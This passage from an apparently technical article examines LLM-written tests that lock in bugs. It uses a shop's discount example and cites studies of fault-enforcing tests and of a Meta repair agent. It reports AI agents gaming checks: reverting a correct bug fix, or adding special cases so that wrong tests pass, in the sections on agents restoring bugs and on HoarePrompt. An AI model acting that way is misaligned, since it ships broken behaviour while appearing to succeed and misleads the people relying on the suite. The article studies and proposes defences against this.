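Requirement: "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off".
Accounting confirmed that nothing there depends on the old price.
```

The other expected values from the same commit are worth checking too, because the same mistake may be in a stored receipt or a checkout test.

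Language models can help sort test failures. At Meta, automatic assessors, some based on rules and some on language models, cut the number of failures that people had to examine by about 70%. An earlier paper, *Multi-agent Assisted Automatic Test Generation for Java JSON Libraries* (2024), asked GPT-4o whether each of 43 failing tests revealed a bug in the library or was itself faulty. The model did better on tests that failed at an assertion, but it struggled to distinguish misuse of the library from a real bug in it. Teams still need to ask someone who knows what the program is for.

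### Why an agent may restore the bug

Suppose the developer skips all this and tells an agent to "make the tests pass". The agent sees that the function returns 90 where the test expects 100, and that the latest change turned `>` into `>=`. Deleting the `=` makes every test pass again.

Read-only tests make an agent more likely to break correct code to satisfy a wrong assertion. They stop it from loosening correct assertions, but also from fixing incorrect ones, so it can only edit the function. The best defence is the bug fix's fail-to-pass test, which fails without the fix and passes with it. If the suite contains both `price(100) == 90` and `price(100) == 100`, no ordinary program can satisfy both, and undoing the fix no longer makes the suite pass. The agent then has a reason to stop and report the contradiction, although it could still add a special case to make both tests pass.

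Meta has seen agents undo changes in this way. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests across the company. A separate program first searches the history for the change that made the test fail and passes it to the agent. Between February and April 2025 the agent proposed 1,589 repairs, and engineers merged 405 of them. In 6 of the 100 comments that the researchers classified, engineers complained that the agent had reverted the change or edited the program when it should have updated the test.

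The team's benchmark could not have revealed the problem because it contained only failures that people had fixed by changing the program. The team then added a check that gives a failing signal when a proposed repair largely undoes the change that broke the test, and also began letting the agent edit tests in some cases.

*HoarePrompt* (2025) describes a case with no earlier fix to undo. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a correct solution to a programming problem, then generated tests with miscalculated expected results. When the solution failed those tests, the model treated the failures as real bugs and added special conditions that made the solution wrong.

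The shop's earlier instruction, to stop when a test contradicts the requirement, needs an addition:

```
If a test fails after a bug fix, do not undo the fix to make it pass.
Report the commit that added the test.
```

### How long wrong expectations last

A wrong expected value causes harm only when somebody changes the behaviour it describes, which may be years later. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, whose classification of tests the first section introduced, asked how many such tests enter real projects and what happens to them.

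The researchers took 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. A program inserted small faults into the functions each pull request had changed, for example by swapping a comparison operator, altering a constant or changing a returned value. The shop's `>` in place of `>=` is this kind of fault. Of 60,780 faults, the researchers kept only those that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose with a test within eight attempts. The kept faults therefore represent mistakes that would have passed the project's checks and been merged.

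For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the lines the pull request had changed. Ordinary tools discard tests that still fail at the end, but Charoosaei and colleagues also kept these to count how many had found the fault.

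| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing share of the tests that pass on the faulty code | 20.7% | 10.7% | 29.0% |

The last row follows from the others and is closer to what a developer would receive. The percentages are rough. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share is wide (8.4% to 26.2%) because a few pull requests account for many of the cases. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one seeded fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

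Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. In one SciPy example, the seeded fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings crashed. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. A reviewer reading the test's only assertion would probably have wondered why the default settings shouldn't work. Even without the tests that expected an error, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one.

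The researchers also ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before the pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the old code did not behave as the test expected, so the models had not simply written tests for the project's earlier behaviour.

**Persistence.** Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of these faults, each with its test, through later pull requests in the same project. At every later version, they reintroduced the fault and ran the test on the code with and without the fault.

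| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test still enforces the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Someone has rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| Test now reveals the fault | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| One of the project's own tests caught the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Almost all the tests that dropped out did so because developers had rewritten the code around the fault. Where the fault could still be put back, at least 99.5% of the tests kept enforcing it, across up to 49 later pull requests and 14 months. Only seven tests began to reveal their fault, all in pandas and all by accident. In five of them, the fault had replaced a required package's name with an empty string, and a later version of the function crashed when it tried to load a package with no name.

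It isn't surprising that wrong tests last this long, because the result of a test like `price(100) == 100` changes only when someone changes what `price` returns for 100, and most work on a project concerns something else. The experiment also had no users to complain and no developers looking for these faults, so it measures how rarely unrelated changes disturb a wrong test, but can't show how soon a team would find one.

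A project that regularly merges generated tests may accumulate several such faults at once. To simulate this, the researchers started at one pull request and moved through the later ones. Wherever a fault was available, they added one at random along with the test that enforces it, allowing at most one fault per source file. They repeated this 246 times, from 91 starting points. At each step they ran every test with all the faults present.

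| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults at the end | 13.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Of these, still enforced by a working test | 12.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Faults caught by the project's own tests, at least | 30.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Faults caught by the project's own tests, at most | 57% | 34% | 41% |

The lower figure counts a fault only if the project's test also fails when that fault is the only one present. The upper figure adds faults for which a test failed only when other faults were present, so it is unclear which fault caused the failure.

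In the simulation, many faults in one program interfered with each other and made tests with wrong expectations fail in only 55 of 44,974 runs. Charoosaei and colleagues call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test, and it doesn't estimate how many bugs a normal project has.

The study has other limits. The faults are tiny edits, and the results may differ for a misread requirement that runs through several functions. The researchers suspect their share of fault-revealing tests is too high, because small faults are easier to find and they had already dropped the faults the model couldn't expose. They used only one small model. They expect stronger models might produce even more fault-enforcing tests, which would fit what Zhao and colleagues found on Defects4J, but they didn't test this.

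The tests targeted lines that the projects' own tests didn't cover, and the researchers picked only faults that the projects' tests had missed at first. The projects' tests would look better on a random sample of bugs.

No one reviewed the tests before they were counted as merged. If reviewers did as well as Honfi and Micskei's students, the share of SciPy's passing tests that enforce a fault would drop from 21% to about 9%. The remaining fault-enforcing tests would still fail when someone fixed the bugs they enforce.

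### When recording current behaviour is the aim

Sometimes a developer wants a test to record whatever the code does. The clearest case is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (2024) points out that refactored code should, by definition, pass every regression test, so a model can propose the new code and generated regression tests can filter out versions that behave differently.

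Migration works the same way. If the shop moves its price calculation from Python to Java, it can run both programs on last year's orders and compare the totals. An order of 100 euros should at first still cost 100 in the new program, even if everyone knows about the discount bug. If the new program also corrected the price, a developer would have to sort the intended differences from the accidental ones. It is easier to move the code first and fix the bug in a separate change.

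The third case is old code with no specification. Feathers calls a test that records what such code does a characterisation test. The developer begins with a test named `x` and an expected value that is certain to be wrong, and lets the failure message supply the real one:

```python
def test_x():
    assert price(100) is None    # fails: "assert 100 is None"
```

The developer then replaces `None` with 100 and gives the test a name that describes the behaviour. Feathers's own example is a function that seems to strip HTML tags from text and turns `<>` into an empty string. Whether that is a bug depends on where the program uses the function. He advises leaving the test in place until someone establishes that the behaviour is wrong, because people may depend on it.

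ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) is uneasy about the step in which the developer edits the test to make it pass, since a slip there can produce an assertion that always holds. Its alternative is to write the expected value at once, see the test pass, and then break the code on purpose once for each assertion.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) describes a workflow that applies the idea to agents. The system first writes characterisation tests for an old program until they cover enough of its lines, branches and critical paths. Every later change by an agent must then pass these tests. The paper notes that the recorded behaviour may include bugs. In the shop example, the workflow would turn the recorded result `price(100) == 100` into a rule without anyone deciding that it should be one, and an agent that later fixed the discount would fail the test.

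Older tools produce the same kind of test in bulk. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* describes an early technique that runs a sequence of calls on the current program, then calls "observer" methods chosen by the user. These methods return information about the program's state, such as the number of connections a point in a network has, and the results become the assertions. Randoop, a test generator for Java, also builds its assertions from the results of running the program, as does EvoSuite. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), most automated test generation is still used to write tests that pass now and guard against later changes.

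Snapshot tests apply characterisation testing to large outputs by comparing the output with a stored file, such as the shop's sample receipt. *Machine Learning and Evolutionary Computing for GUI-based Regression Testing* (2018) describes this as tool support for characterisation testing, with libraries such as Approval Tests storing and comparing the files.

The Rust compiler has thousands of such tests. According to rustc-dev-guide's *UI tests*, developers normally generate the expected messages with the `--bless` option and then inspect them by hand. They must also write the expected errors as comments in the test program. The guide says this duplication helps avoid mistakes, because the stored files are usually generated. The shop could do the same by keeping a stored receipt and adding one handwritten assertion that the total is 90.

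Recorded values also create work when the code changes, because somebody has to judge each failure. At Meta, tests generated to pass on one version of the code failed about 1% of the time when Becker and colleagues ran them on code changes. If that rate held elsewhere, 50 recorded tests would produce about 50 failures over 100 changes to the code they cover. Engineers at Meta needed only a few minutes to dismiss a failure caused by an intended change, but they were asked about changes they had just written. A developer who finds an unexplained `100` in a test two years later will need longer.

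### Labelling recorded behaviour

A label saves that developer the first step of the procedure. In pytest, a team can define a marker of its own (and register it in `pytest.ini`):

```python
@pytest.mark.observed    # recorded from the code, no requirement found
def test_order_at_threshold():
    assert price(100) == 100
```

When a test with this marker fails, a person should decide whether the change in behavior was intended. For other tests, the code should be checked first. Agents can follow the same rule if they are not allowed to add the marker to existing tests, which would give them another way to excuse failures. New tests that cite no requirement should have the marker by default, and a developer can remove it after finding the sentence in the requirements that supports the expected value.

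If the team knows that the behaviour is wrong but can't fix it yet, as in the case of the accounting program, the test can state the correct price instead:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="accounting still expects 100")
def test_order_at_threshold():
    assert price(100) == 90
```

A strict `xfail` marker tells pytest to expect a test to fail. The suite passes while the bug exists and fails once someone fixes it, which reminds the team to remove the marker. An agent that reads the test finds the correct expected value in it.

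Some projects already use labels of this kind. The Rust compiler's tests have a `known-bug` header for behaviour that developers know is wrong. According to the compiler's guide, this keeps a test ready for when someone fixes the bug, and the test fails if an unrelated change fixes it first. Randoop writes its error-revealing tests and its regression tests to separate files, so a developer can at least see which ones only record behaviour. Neither approach covers the most common case, in which nobody knows whether the recorded behaviour is right.

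No published study seems to have measured whether such labels help people decide faster or lead agents to undo fewer correct fixes. An experiment would be fairly simple, since the Charoosaei study already supplies thousands of faults with tests that enforce them. Researchers could fix each fault, ask an agent to deal with the failing test, both with and without the label, and count how often it restores the fault.
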